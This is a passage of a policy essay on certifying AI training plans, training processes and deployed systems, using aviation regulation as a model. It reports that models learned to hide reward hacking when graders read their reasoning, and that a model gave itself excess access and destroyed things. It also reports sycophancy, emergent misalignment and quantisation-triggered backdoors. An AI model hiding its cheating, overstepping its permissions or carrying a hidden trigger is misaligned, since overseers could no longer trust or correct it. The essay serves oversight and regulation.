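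Developers can sometimes deliberately improve a model's tendencies. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, report that training for beneficial traits in realistic situations improved scores on dozens of tests, including some in areas the training didn't cover. This is a good reason to include such training in a plan. But a regulator would still have to test the finished model to learn whether the training had worked for that model, especially if the developer had changed the earlier stages.

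### What a plan can fix in advance

The strongest argument for approving training plans is that some requirements are useful even if no one can predict the model's character. One is a limit on compute. Anyone with access to the records can add up the operations, and the scaling results link compute to loss and, less reliably, to capabilities. Another is security, because protection against theft is useful whether or not the model turns out to be honest.

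A plan can also exclude data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing text about dangerous biology before training would leave a model without that knowledge. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, which removed about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. A more selective version used a small AI model to keep harmless documents that the list had flagged in the later training data. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the compute needed for training.

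The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats, and on one version of the test they scored no better than chance. Their general knowledge did not noticeably suffer. They also resisted relearning the knowledge about biological threats through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models protected only by post-training could withstand.

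This is the strongest experimental support for plan approval, because a decision made before training had a large and lasting effect on the finished model. Filtering would also be fairly easy to turn into a rule, since the plan would specify the filter and inspectors could run it on a sample of the data. Some frontier developers already filter their data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had published precise details of what they removed or how well it worked.

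The experiments have important limits. When the researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well, so a model with web search could recover some of what the filter had removed. A post-training safeguard helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied passages. The tests also measured factual knowledge related to biological weapons, not the ability to build them.

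Scale is another concern. By the usual estimate, training one of these models took

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.3 × 10²² FLOP,

or about one thirteen-thousandth of Larkspur's planned run. A far more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology left in its data, and nobody has tested this at that scale.

Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on tendencies. Other researchers have removed toxic text from training data without reliably making their models harder to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference arises because detailed scientific facts come from few documents, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or to go along with a harmful request. A training plan could probably keep a particular laboratory method out of the data, but developers have no similar set of documents to delete to prevent dishonesty.

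### Pilot models and prototype aircraft

The FAA also relies on a small number of examples when it approves a type design. If three prototypes pass their tests, then on statistics alone the FAA could be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about 63 percent of later aircraft would fail. It can be far more confident because the prototypes are full-sized, every later aircraft has to match the same drawings, and engineers know why a wing of that shape and material will hold.

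A developer's pilot models are much smaller than the planned one, so they resemble the scale models used in wind tunnels. Wind-tunnel tests are useful because engineers know how to convert the forces on a small wing into those on a large one. Scaling laws similarly let developers predict a large model's loss, and some of its test scores, from smaller models, but nobody has a comparable rule for honesty.

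Repeating the training at full size would help but would be extremely expensive. Even if Larkspur ran its whole post-training stage 20 times and every model behaved well, those results alone would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that fewer than about 14 percent of further runs would go wrong. By then it would make more sense to pick one of the 20 models, test it thoroughly and release it.

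Approving a plan could therefore certify a limit on compute, the security of the data centre and the filter applied to the data, provided the developer keeps to the plan. It could include a loss forecast with a narrow margin and capability forecasts with wide ones. It could also require methods that make behaviour more consistent. For example, Feng and colleagues cut the variation in admitting failure by more than half by penalising drift from the starting model on failed puzzles, though their smaller models then solved fewer puzzles. Approval could not certify that the finished model will be honest or will not cheat, which a regulator can find out only by examining the model.

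## What would approval of a training process check?

To approve a training process, a regulator would examine the developer's procedures for ensuring that every training run follows its plan, much as the FAA examines a factory's quality system. For example, a rule that excludes dangerous biology documents from training is useful only if the developer's filter ran on the data used to train the model. Approval would not show that the plan was wise or that the model was safe.

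### A quality system for training

Most of the procedures that the FAA requires of a factory have a fairly direct counterpart in training.

| In a factory | In training | What an inspector could examine |
|---|---|---|
| Design data control | One approved version of the datasets, code, reward signals and settings | The versions that each job actually loaded |
| Supplier control | Rules for firms that supply data, write training exercises or test models | Samples of delivered work and incident reports |
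| Inspection between steps | Checks of the data before pretraining, of each exercise and its grading code before reinforcement learning, and of the checkpoint after each stage | Results, and the name of the person who could have stopped the run |
| Control of nonconforming parts | A hold on affected checkpoints until an authorised person decides whether to keep, retrain or discard them | Past decisions and the reasons for them |
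| Corrective action | A search for the cause, in other runs as well | Whether the same fault came back |
| Internal audit and records | Reviewers from outside the training team, with logs that nobody can quietly edit | Audit findings, and a sample of logs |

Control over who can change a training run needs more attention than it gets in a factory, because one engineer with the right password can alter a dataset in seconds. A second person should approve each change, and these controls must cover AI agents as well as staff. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company uses its model Claude Mythos Preview heavily for coding and generating data, but does not let it manage access permissions.

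Departures from a training plan are normal, and some are improvements. When Anthropic's staff first tried Mythos Preview, it sometimes gave itself more access than it should have or destroyed things while working around an obstacle. Anthropic added training exercises that penalised this behaviour. It made them unlike its safety tests and did not adjust them to raise the test scores, so that better scores would reflect better behaviour. A regulator should allow such changes, but it would want a record of who approved each one and which tests the developer then repeated.

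### Google's accidental penalty

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. If training penalises a model for what it writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to keep cheating but leave out the evidence. Developers who want to rely on this reasoning therefore try to keep it away from the software that assigns rewards.

When Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, it described a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Dragan and Popa (2026) presented the release in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, alongside Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

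*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the report's measurements. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61 percent less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of cases in which the model hacked without mentioning it rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts in a batch of work at the start and 26 percent more, or 1,260, in an equal batch at the end. The number of silent shortcuts would then have risen from

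1,000 × 0.112 = 112 to 1,260 × 0.364 ≈ 459,

roughly a fourfold increase. This is only an estimate, because the 26 percent refers to suspicious features and not to confirmed shortcuts. But anyone who judged the run by the model's reasoning would have thought that the cheating was going away.

In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, although we can't infer much from one small run about how large the effect would be in a frontier model. OpenAI had earlier produced the same pattern on purpose by penalising a model for reasoning about cheating. The model learned to hide its intentions.

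### Which control would have caught it?

Inspecting the finished model would have been a poor way to find Google's error, because the error made the model look more honest. Good logs would not have been enough either, since they would have recorded the wrong grading code. The error was easiest to see when somebody connected the grader to the model's output, just as Boeing's missing bolts were easiest to see at one point in production.

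The best control is therefore to check, before the run starts, what the grader receives. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a simple way to automate this check. The developer takes a finished exercise, changes only the written reasoning and grades it again. If the score changes by more than the grader's usual random variation, the grader is using the reasoning. The check works only if the plan prohibits the grader from using the reasoning. Otherwise, an engineer has no reason to treat the result as a fault.

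The developer has a second chance during the run, when it can compare signs of hacking in the solutions with signs of hacking in the reasoning. In Google's run the two moved in opposite directions, which should have prompted someone to stop and look. This kind of monitoring can work quickly. While training was still under way, OpenAI's team noticed two hacks that affected nearly all of a model's training environments.

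### The same fault at Anthropic

Redwood Research, an AI safety group, counts three cases in which Anthropic exposed a model's reasoning to the signals used in training. With Claude Opus 4, the company seems not to have clearly decided whether to avoid this, which is a failure to control the specification. With Opus 4.6, a technical error exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01 percent of samples, mostly near the end of training.

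The largest error gave the grading code access to the model's reasoning in about 8 percent of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. These were exercises on operating a computer, office work and some science and mathematics. The same error had affected the training of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know how much the error changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thinks it plausible that it affected the model's ability to reason without showing it or to keep secrets.

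Redwood Research argues that an auditor who read 100 random grader inputs would probably have found it. The arithmetic supports this. If 8 percent of inputs contain the fault, the chance that a random sample of 100 contains at least one of them is

1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.98 percent,

and even 36 inputs would be enough for a 95 percent chance. The auditor must know what to look for, of course. Random sampling is much worse at finding the smaller error. At a rate of 0.01 percent, 100 inputs would reveal it less than 1 percent of the time, and a 95 percent chance would require about 30,000. Automatic checks of every exercise make more sense for faults that rare.

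Redwood Research estimates that noticing the larger error in the earlier models would have taken a few hours, and building a reliable check for new exercises a couple of weeks, though it admits these figures are speculative. It also points out that Anthropic did not rely much on readable reasoning in its safety argument, and so probably took more care elsewhere. That is a fair defence of the company's priorities, but corrective action is supposed to prevent faults from recurring across models, and a regulator that saw this one recur should doubt the developer's other procedures too.

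Anthropic inspects its exercises before training and monitors episodes during training. Through inspection it found and fixed numerous problems but missed others, and it has not measured how many inspection catches. To test the monitor, Anthropic ran it on known examples of reward hacking and found that it would have rated about 90 percent of the hacks as severe. The monitor missed one hack because the training prompt had permitted it, as inoculation prompting requires. An inspector would have to know about such permissions to tell an approved method from a fault.

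Anthropic said its errors were not a significant safety risk at Mythos Preview's level of capability, but that the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models. A process approval could therefore require the developer to fix particular gaps before it starts the next large training run. The developer must also be willing to stop training. The commentary *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems* reports that Anthropic later paused its riskiest reinforcement learning because of what its models were learning from the data.

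### Contractors

AI developers buy data, training exercises and tests from other firms, and several developers may use the same supplier. In late July 2026 the testing company Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had breached outside systems during its tests. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular described all four cases as a single issue, but the developers disclosed them separately, with Google last. A regulator that inspected one developer at a time could easily have missed the connection. It would do better to require suppliers to report serious incidents to it directly, as well as through their customers.

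Anthropic explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Boeing's production certificate makes it answerable for its suppliers' work. A training approval could do the same for AI developers, so that they could not treat such commitments as optional.

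Contractors can also fall outside a developer's safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such gap. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's disclosure, the gap went unnoticed for eleven months. The fault was in safeguards, not a training run, but a routine count of the traffic each filter examined would have exposed it.

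### Internal and outside audits

An internal audit is more convincing if the auditor did not do the work and is free to criticize it. Anthropic has an internal stress-testing team that reviews its risk reports. For the August 2026 report, Anthropic also asked Mythos 5, one of its own models, for a review and gave it access to internal messages, documents and code. A model can read far more of a company's records than a human auditor. But it may share the faults it is supposed to find, especially if they come from training methods used on the whole model family.

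Outside reviewers have been willing to disagree with Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received unpublished material for its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and concluded that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. In an earlier pilot, METR and the stress-testing team both accepted Anthropic's assessment of the level of risk but questioned some of the evidence. Partly as a result, Anthropic changed its training practices, including to make models' reasoning easier to monitor. The later errors show that a company can adopt a good policy after an audit and still fail to carry it out, so auditors need to return and check that the policy is being followed.

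They also need to look at the right version of the model. Anthropic now reviews a model before its staff use it widely, but thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that most or all of the evidence comes from older checkpoints. To prevent this kind of mismatch, the FAA prohibits changes to a prototype between its conformity check and its test. A developer that keeps training its model during the review should at least have to repeat the most important tests on the final checkpoint.

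### Evidence that a run followed its plan

A regulator that arrives after training can use several kinds of evidence. Logs show which data, code and settings each job loaded. Stored checkpoints show how the weights changed. Computing records show how long the chips ran, which helps the regulator find work the developer did not report.

Suppose Larkspur carries out its run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. The run should take

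3 × 10²⁶ ÷ (10⁵ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 7.5 million seconds,

or about 87 days. If the chips were busy for 110 days, Larkspur would have to explain about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is enough for another large model. Failed hardware or discarded experiments might account for it. Computing records would not have helped with Google's error, since applying a penalty to the wrong text takes almost no extra computation.

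Evaluators who work inside the company could watch changes as they happen and ask why somebody made them. They are probably the best protection against honest mistakes, provided they can see the grading code. They would find it harder to expose a company that kept a second set of records, and a regulator needs technical proof to detect that.

### How proof of training data works

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud's *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) proposed a method that lets a developer show an inspector which data produced a given set of weights.

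1. Before training, the developer commits to its dataset by handing over a hash, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the data. The starting weights and the order of the data come from a random seed that the developer cannot choose to suit itself.
2. During training, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals, and records the data and code used between them.
3. After training, the inspector picks some of these intervals, starts from the checkpoint at the beginning of each and repeats the training. The result should almost match the next saved checkpoint.
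4. For the other intervals, the inspector uses a cheaper test. A model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on. If it shows no such improvement on the data listed for an interval, the developer probably used something else.

Rounding differences have little time to build up because each repetition starts from a saved checkpoint. But repeating a few intervals is unlikely to catch a small deception. If a run has 1,000 intervals and the developer falsified 100 of them, repeating ten at random finds at least one false interval 65 percent of the time. If the developer falsified only one, the chance is 1 percent. The test that takes less compute helps because the inspector can apply it to every interval, but it can miss a small amount of added data, which may be enough to plant a hidden trigger.

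The inspector must also see the data, code and weights, which are a developer's most valuable secrets. The experiments used small language models trained to predict text. Reinforcement learning is harder to check because the model generates much of its own training material, often while using outside tools that may respond differently the next time.

Shavit's related proposal, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), would have AI chips occasionally save fingerprints of the weights they are processing. Inspectors could then sample chips and look for undeclared training. This would require suitable chips and a reliable record of who owns them.

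More recent work has made repetition more exact. In *Verde* (2025), Arun and colleagues have two computers run the same job. If the results differ, a referee finds the first step where they diverged and recomputes only one operation from that step. The method works only if at least one of the computers follows the procedure correctly. It also requires software that gives identical results on different chips, which the team built. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (He, 2025) describes sending one prompt to a large model 1,000 times with randomness turned off and getting 80 different answers. After changes to the underlying routines, all 1,000 answers matched, but the model ran more slowly. Those changes should make reinforcement learning easier to repeat, though a developer would have to accept the slower speed during the original run.

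### Existing ways to approve an organisation

The EU's AI Act requires a quality system, but mainly for AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit. Under Article 17, the provider of a high-risk system must document its procedures for design control, testing before and after development, data management, handling of changes, incident reports, records and staff responsibilities. These procedures cover most of the table above, but a frontier model does not fall under Article 17 merely because it is powerful. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that lawmakers have postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for most sensitive uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

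Annex VII of the Act adds an assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated for this work. The notified body examines the provider's quality system and the technical documentation of the AI system. It can get access to the training data and, if other checks prove insufficient, to the model itself. If the training data does not meet the requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. After approval, the notified body carries out periodic audits. Few providers will go through this, because the Act allows self-assessment for most of the sensitive uses it lists. The main exception is biometric systems whose providers have not fully applied recognised standards.

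EU product law often assesses a product's design and its production separately. Under modules B and D, a common pairing, a notified body examines a specimen or design of the product and then approves the quality system for producing it, much like a type certificate and a production certificate. Under module H, the notified body approves a quality system that covers both design and production. This suits model training better, because engineers are still deciding what the model will be while they train it. In the stricter form of module H, the notified body also examines the design. A frontier model would need an equivalent examination, because good procedures can still produce a model that cheats.

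Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) proposed in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that rules should apply to a company based on its characteristics, such as spending a billion dollars a year on AI research, rather than on whether one of its models crossed a compute threshold. Much of the risk comes from activities that involve several models, or no model that the company sells, such as internal research. The argument fits process approval well because a company may use the same engineers and grading software for every model it trains. But it mainly addresses whom to regulate and leaves open much of what an inspector would check.

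The United States has begun a voluntary version. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. The commitments implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29. Minimum standards for internal controls, which will determine what the auditors measure, are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring them. If the standards require a developer to have controls but not to test them, an auditor could approve a company whose grader reads the model's reasoning in 8 percent of exercises.

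### Few large models, many variants

Approving the training process would save a regulator little work on a developer's few very large pretraining runs. It would still be worth doing for those runs because it could catch faults that tests of the finished model are likely to miss, such as penalizing the model's written reasoning.

The saving is much larger for variants. Larkspur's customers have 400 fine-tuned versions of its coding model. If a full evaluation takes 20 staff-days, evaluating all of them would take 8,000. Suppose the regulator instead spends 500 staff-days auditing the fine-tuning service and fully evaluates 20 variants chosen at random. The total is

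500 + (20 × 20) = 900 staff-days.

As with 20 repeated training runs, almost 14 percent of the variants, or more than 50 models, could still be bad despite a perfect result. The regulator would have to rely on the audit for the rest of its confidence. That reliance is reasonable for a fault the service can reliably screen out, such as a dataset full of instructions for making weapons. It is much less reasonable for dishonesty, because nobody knows how to recognise in advance which harmless-looking customer data will change a model's character.

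## What would a certificate for a deployed AI system cover?

An airworthiness certificate identifies one aircraft by its model and serial number, so an inspector can find it and compare it with the approved design. An AI system's boundaries are less obvious because its behaviour depends on more than its weights. A useful certificate would have to cover the whole deployment configuration and record each part.

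| Part | What the certificate would record | How an inspector could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A hash of the file | Recalculate the hash on the servers |
| System prompt | A hash of the text, or limits on what customers may write | Capture the text that actually reaches the model |
| Tools | Each tool and what the model may do with it | Try actions outside the limits |
| Safeguards | Filters, monitors and their settings | Send requests that they should block |
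| Serving software | Version, types of chip and any rounding of the weights | Send the same requests to the live system and a reference copy |
| Permitted users and uses | Who has access, and for what | Sample accounts and logs |

### What a hash proves

A cryptographic hash, unlike an ordinary checksum, also protects against forgery, because nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If the file on a server has the same hash as the one the regulator tested, the weights are the same.

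The hash doesn't show whether those weights are safe. It also doesn't show how much they have changed, since altering one weight slightly and retraining the whole model both produce a completely different hash. A match proves only that the approved file is on the server, and a dishonest developer could leave it there while answering requests with another model. To detect that, an inspector could send the same requests to the live system and to a reference copy, then compare the answers. This works best with software that gives identical answers to the same request every time. Engineers have built such software, but it runs more slowly.

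### The same weights on faulty servers

In April 2024, users complained that Anthropic's Claude 3 had become worse since its release. The company's Jason Clinton replied that the model file had never changed and that every server ran exactly the same software (quoted in Willison, 2024). A hash of the model file could have confirmed that the file was unchanged, but not that the servers ran the same software, and the serving software did go wrong in August 2025.

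Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes Claude's performance problems to infrastructure alone. On August 5, the system began sending about 0.8 percent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could accept much longer texts. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 made the problem worse. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). About 30 percent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users were affected much more than others.

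A second fault began on August 25. A wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. The third fault was in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. The fault sometimes made the system discard the most probable next token. A workaround had hidden this bug since December 2024, until engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. The bug came and went depending on unrelated operations and on whether debugging tools were running.

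Anthropic's tests missed all this partly because the model often recovers from an isolated mistake. Averages also hide rare faults. Suppose a model normally scores 80 percent on a test of 1,000 questions but only 60 percent on misrouted ones. Its overall score would fall by

0.008 × 20 = 0.16 points

in early August, and by 3.2 points at the peak. Chance alone typically moves such a score by about 1.3 points, so the test would miss the early fault and might catch the later one.

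The choice of test site matters too. On Google's cloud service, the routing fault affected less than 0.0004 percent of requests, so an inspector who tested Sonnet 4 there would almost certainly have found nothing. Anthropic has since decided to run quality tests continuously on its live systems. A certificate should require continuous tests on every service that offers the model, because a single test before release can't find a fault that begins months later.

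### Prompts

Changing a system prompt is easier than changing a server and can have more serious effects. On May 14, 2025, somebody altered the prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on the social network X. Grok began making statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes xAI as saying that the change was unauthorised and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The company then began publishing its prompts for public review.

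On July 7, an update to other software added outdated instructions to those Grok received. Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the instructions were live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. The company traced the behaviour to a few lines, including ones that told Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering and not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct".

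A hash of the prompt could have revealed both changes within seconds, but only if the software calculated it from the text that reached the model. In July, a hash of the stored prompt might still have matched, because the extra instructions came from elsewhere.

Some influences on a model's behaviour are outside its configuration. Willison (2025) quoted xAI's explanation that when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found the viral "MechaHitler" meme. Its answer could therefore change when the web changed, without anyone at xAI editing a file. A certificate can limit where a model may search, but the content it finds there may still change.

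### Updates that pass their tests

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026 that made its answers worse without affecting the API or the underlying serving system. One lowered the default amount of reasoning. Another was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it again at every later turn, so the model no longer had access to the reasoning behind its earlier choices. The bug had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test.

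The last change added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of answers. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks without finding a problem, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3 percent drop on one evaluation. The company removed the line after four days. It now plans to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model and release riskier changes gradually.

OpenAI had a more serious failure with an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy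 in check.

The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. It finished the release on Friday, April 25, and changed the system prompt on Sunday night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

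A regulator who relied on the same tests would probably have approved the update. The user trial may even have been misleading, since people often like an agreeable answer. Two simple requirements could have reduced the harm. The first would let an expert's unexplained doubts delay a release until someone has investigated them. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases on this kind of evidence. The second would require the developer to keep the previous certified version ready to run.

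### Small training changes with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that seems unrelated to the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and did not mention the flaws. When asked a set of open questions on other subjects, the resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, and some proposed that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

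The apparent intention behind the examples seems to matter. The effect disappeared when users in the training data asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The researchers also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. It almost never gave a misaligned answer without the trigger, so it would have passed ordinary tests.

The effect also occurs without code. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it with bad medical, risky financial and dangerous sports advice. Up to 40 percent of answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion weights. Researchers have also seen wider misbehaviour in models that learned to cheat on coding exercises, and this is probably the same phenomenon.

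More encouragingly, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., OpenAI, 2025) found that a pattern of activity inside the model, which it linked to a "toxic persona", predicted the problem. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed the problem. A fine-tuning service could check for this pattern as well as for bad answers, though nobody has shown that this check would catch every case.

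### When existing rules require a new assessment

To apply the European Commission's one-third test, a customer that modifies a general-purpose model needs to know the model's original training compute. According to the law firm Freshfields, customers who don't know that figure and can't estimate it instead use a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other model.

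These limits would miss fine-tuning that causes emergent misalignment. If the 6,000 examples averaged 500 tokens, training Larkspur's model on them once would take about 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a 300,000th of the fallback threshold for a model with systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* defends the high threshold as a way to let companies build on existing models without excessive paperwork. That argument is reasonable for documentation duties, but the threshold is a poor way to decide which models need new safety tests.

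For high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, the AI Act has a better test, based on the effects of a change. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment, but under EU product guidance the provider need not repeat tests on anything the change does not affect.

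The exception for planned changes gives providers a reason to describe their future updates broadly. A plan that simply allowed "retraining on new data" would cover almost any update, so an assessor should insist on measurable limits. Schnurr also gives the example of a hospital that uses several AI systems. One estimates the risk of surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm after the operation. A planned update to the first could make the second less reliable, even though nobody had changed the second.

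General-purpose systems are harder to fit into this scheme because they have no first assessment for a specific purpose. Many small updates can also add up to a large change. Schnurr suggests that regulators could periodically check whether they have, much as the FAA considers earlier changes to a design together with the latest one.

Anthropic's June 2026 framework would require a new system card, a public document on a model's capabilities and tests, for the general release of two kinds of model. The first is materially more capable in a listed area of catastrophic risk than anything the developer has deployed before. The second has materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar or greater ability.

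These triggers also concern effects, but they have gaps. Sycophancy is not a listed risk, so the GPT-4o update would probably not have needed a card. Because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, a developer's models could also become much more capable in small steps without ever reaching the first trigger. The baseline for safeguards is steadier, because an early model with strong protection remains available for comparison.

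### A draft classification

The FAA's categories could be adapted for AI as follows.

| Kind of change | Test | Route to approval |
|---|---|---|
| Already covered | Within limits that the certificate sets, such as a customer's prompt for a permitted use | Keep a record |
| Minor | No new training, access or users, no weaker safeguards, and results within agreed limits on a fixed set of tests | Developer approves it, releases it gradually and keeps a log for the regulator |
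| Major | Further training, a new power to act, weaker safeguards, a wider group of users, or any result outside the limits | Regulator or its delegate reviews the change before release and amends the certificate |
| New system | Earlier test results are no longer good evidence about most of the system's behaviour | New certificate |

AI developers often can't predict the effect of one sentence in a prompt, so they would have to run the fixed tests on every change the certificate doesn't already cover before they could call it minor.

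Suppose Larkspur wants to make five changes.

**Adding a line to the system prompt to shorten answers** would start as a minor change. The tests should include long and difficult programming tasks, because shorter answers are likely to do damage there. If the scores fell outside the agreed limits, the change would become major.

**A move to a different type of chip** is also minor if the new servers give equivalent results. Larkspur should compare them with the old ones on live traffic, because a fault like those at Anthropic may appear only on one type of chip or only for some requests.

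Quantising Larkspur by rounding each weight from 16 bits to 4 would shrink its 500 billion weights from about 1,000 gigabytes to 250 and completely change the hash. Most of a model's behaviour usually survives quantisation, but a regulator should not assume so. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira et al., 2024) showed that a model can be built to behave normally at full precision but write insecure code once quantised. The first use of a quantisation method should therefore count as a major change, and the safety tests should be repeated on the smaller model. Later uses of the same method could count as minor.

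**Giving the coding model a tool that can change a customer's live database** is a major change. The weights stay the same, but a mistake that used to produce a bad suggestion could now delete records. Adding a calculator would probably be a minor change.

**Fine-tuning by a customer** is a major change because it involves further training, regardless of how much compute it uses. If the regulator approves Larkspur's fine-tuning service instead of each customer's model, the service's tests must cover subjects outside the customer's data, or they would miss effects like those Betley and colleagues found.

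### Who holds the approval for someone else's change?

The AI Act has a rough counterpart to aviation's supplemental type certificate. It makes a third party the provider if that party substantially modifies a high-risk system or turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one. A new purpose can make a system high-risk even if the model doesn't change. For example, a company that uses a general chatbot to build a tool for ranking job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

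Whoever can control and test a change should be responsible for it. When a customer fine-tunes a model through Larkspur's API, Larkspur keeps the weights and runs the training, so it should hold the approval for the service. The customer should be responsible for its data and for how it uses the fine-tuned model. If the customer uses the model for a purpose that Larkspur's certificate does not permit, it should need its own approval.

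Only the company that downloads and modifies a model's weights could realistically hold an approval for the new version. It may struggle to prove much, because it usually hasn't seen the original training data or the developer's test results. The AI Act requires a system's original provider to give the new provider necessary information and reasonable technical access, unless the original provider has clearly ruled out changing its system into a high-risk one. Schnurr finds no direct duty on the modifier to tell the original provider about the change. An AI regulator should add one, because a developer that learns of a fault in its model can't warn modifiers it doesn't know about.

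### Recall

Recall can be faster than in aviation as long as the developer runs the model on its own servers. OpenAI replaced the faulty GPT-4o for all its users in about a day, whereas airlines have until 2029 to fit the latest protections to existing 737 MAX aircraft. The regulator needs the power to order such a withdrawal, but Anthropic's framework suggests that power only for extreme cases.

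Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall every copy. The FAA can order any airliner's registered owner to stop flying it, but people can copy a weights file without leaving a record of who has it. The quantised version of Larkspur's model is 250 gigabytes and would fit on an ordinary external drive.

A regulator could still make the developer stop distributing the file, order hosting sites to remove it and forbid businesses to use it. Most businesses would probably comply, which would reduce accidental harm, but these orders would do little to stop a criminal with a private copy. Publishing the file's hash would help hosting sites recognise exact copies, but anyone could defeat the check by altering one weight. The developer could release a corrected version, but anyone who preferred the dangerous one would have no reason to install it.

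A model with open weights therefore needs a stricter test before release than one the developer can withdraw. Evaluators should assume that users will remove the safeguards, fine-tune the model and connect their own tools, and should test it with all of these changes. The certificate could then cover only the dangers that remain acceptable after those changes, since conditions on prompts, filters and permitted users would bind only people willing to follow them. EU law takes a small step in this direction. According to the European Commission, developers of open models are exempt from some documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

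## Are there requirements an AI model could be certified against?

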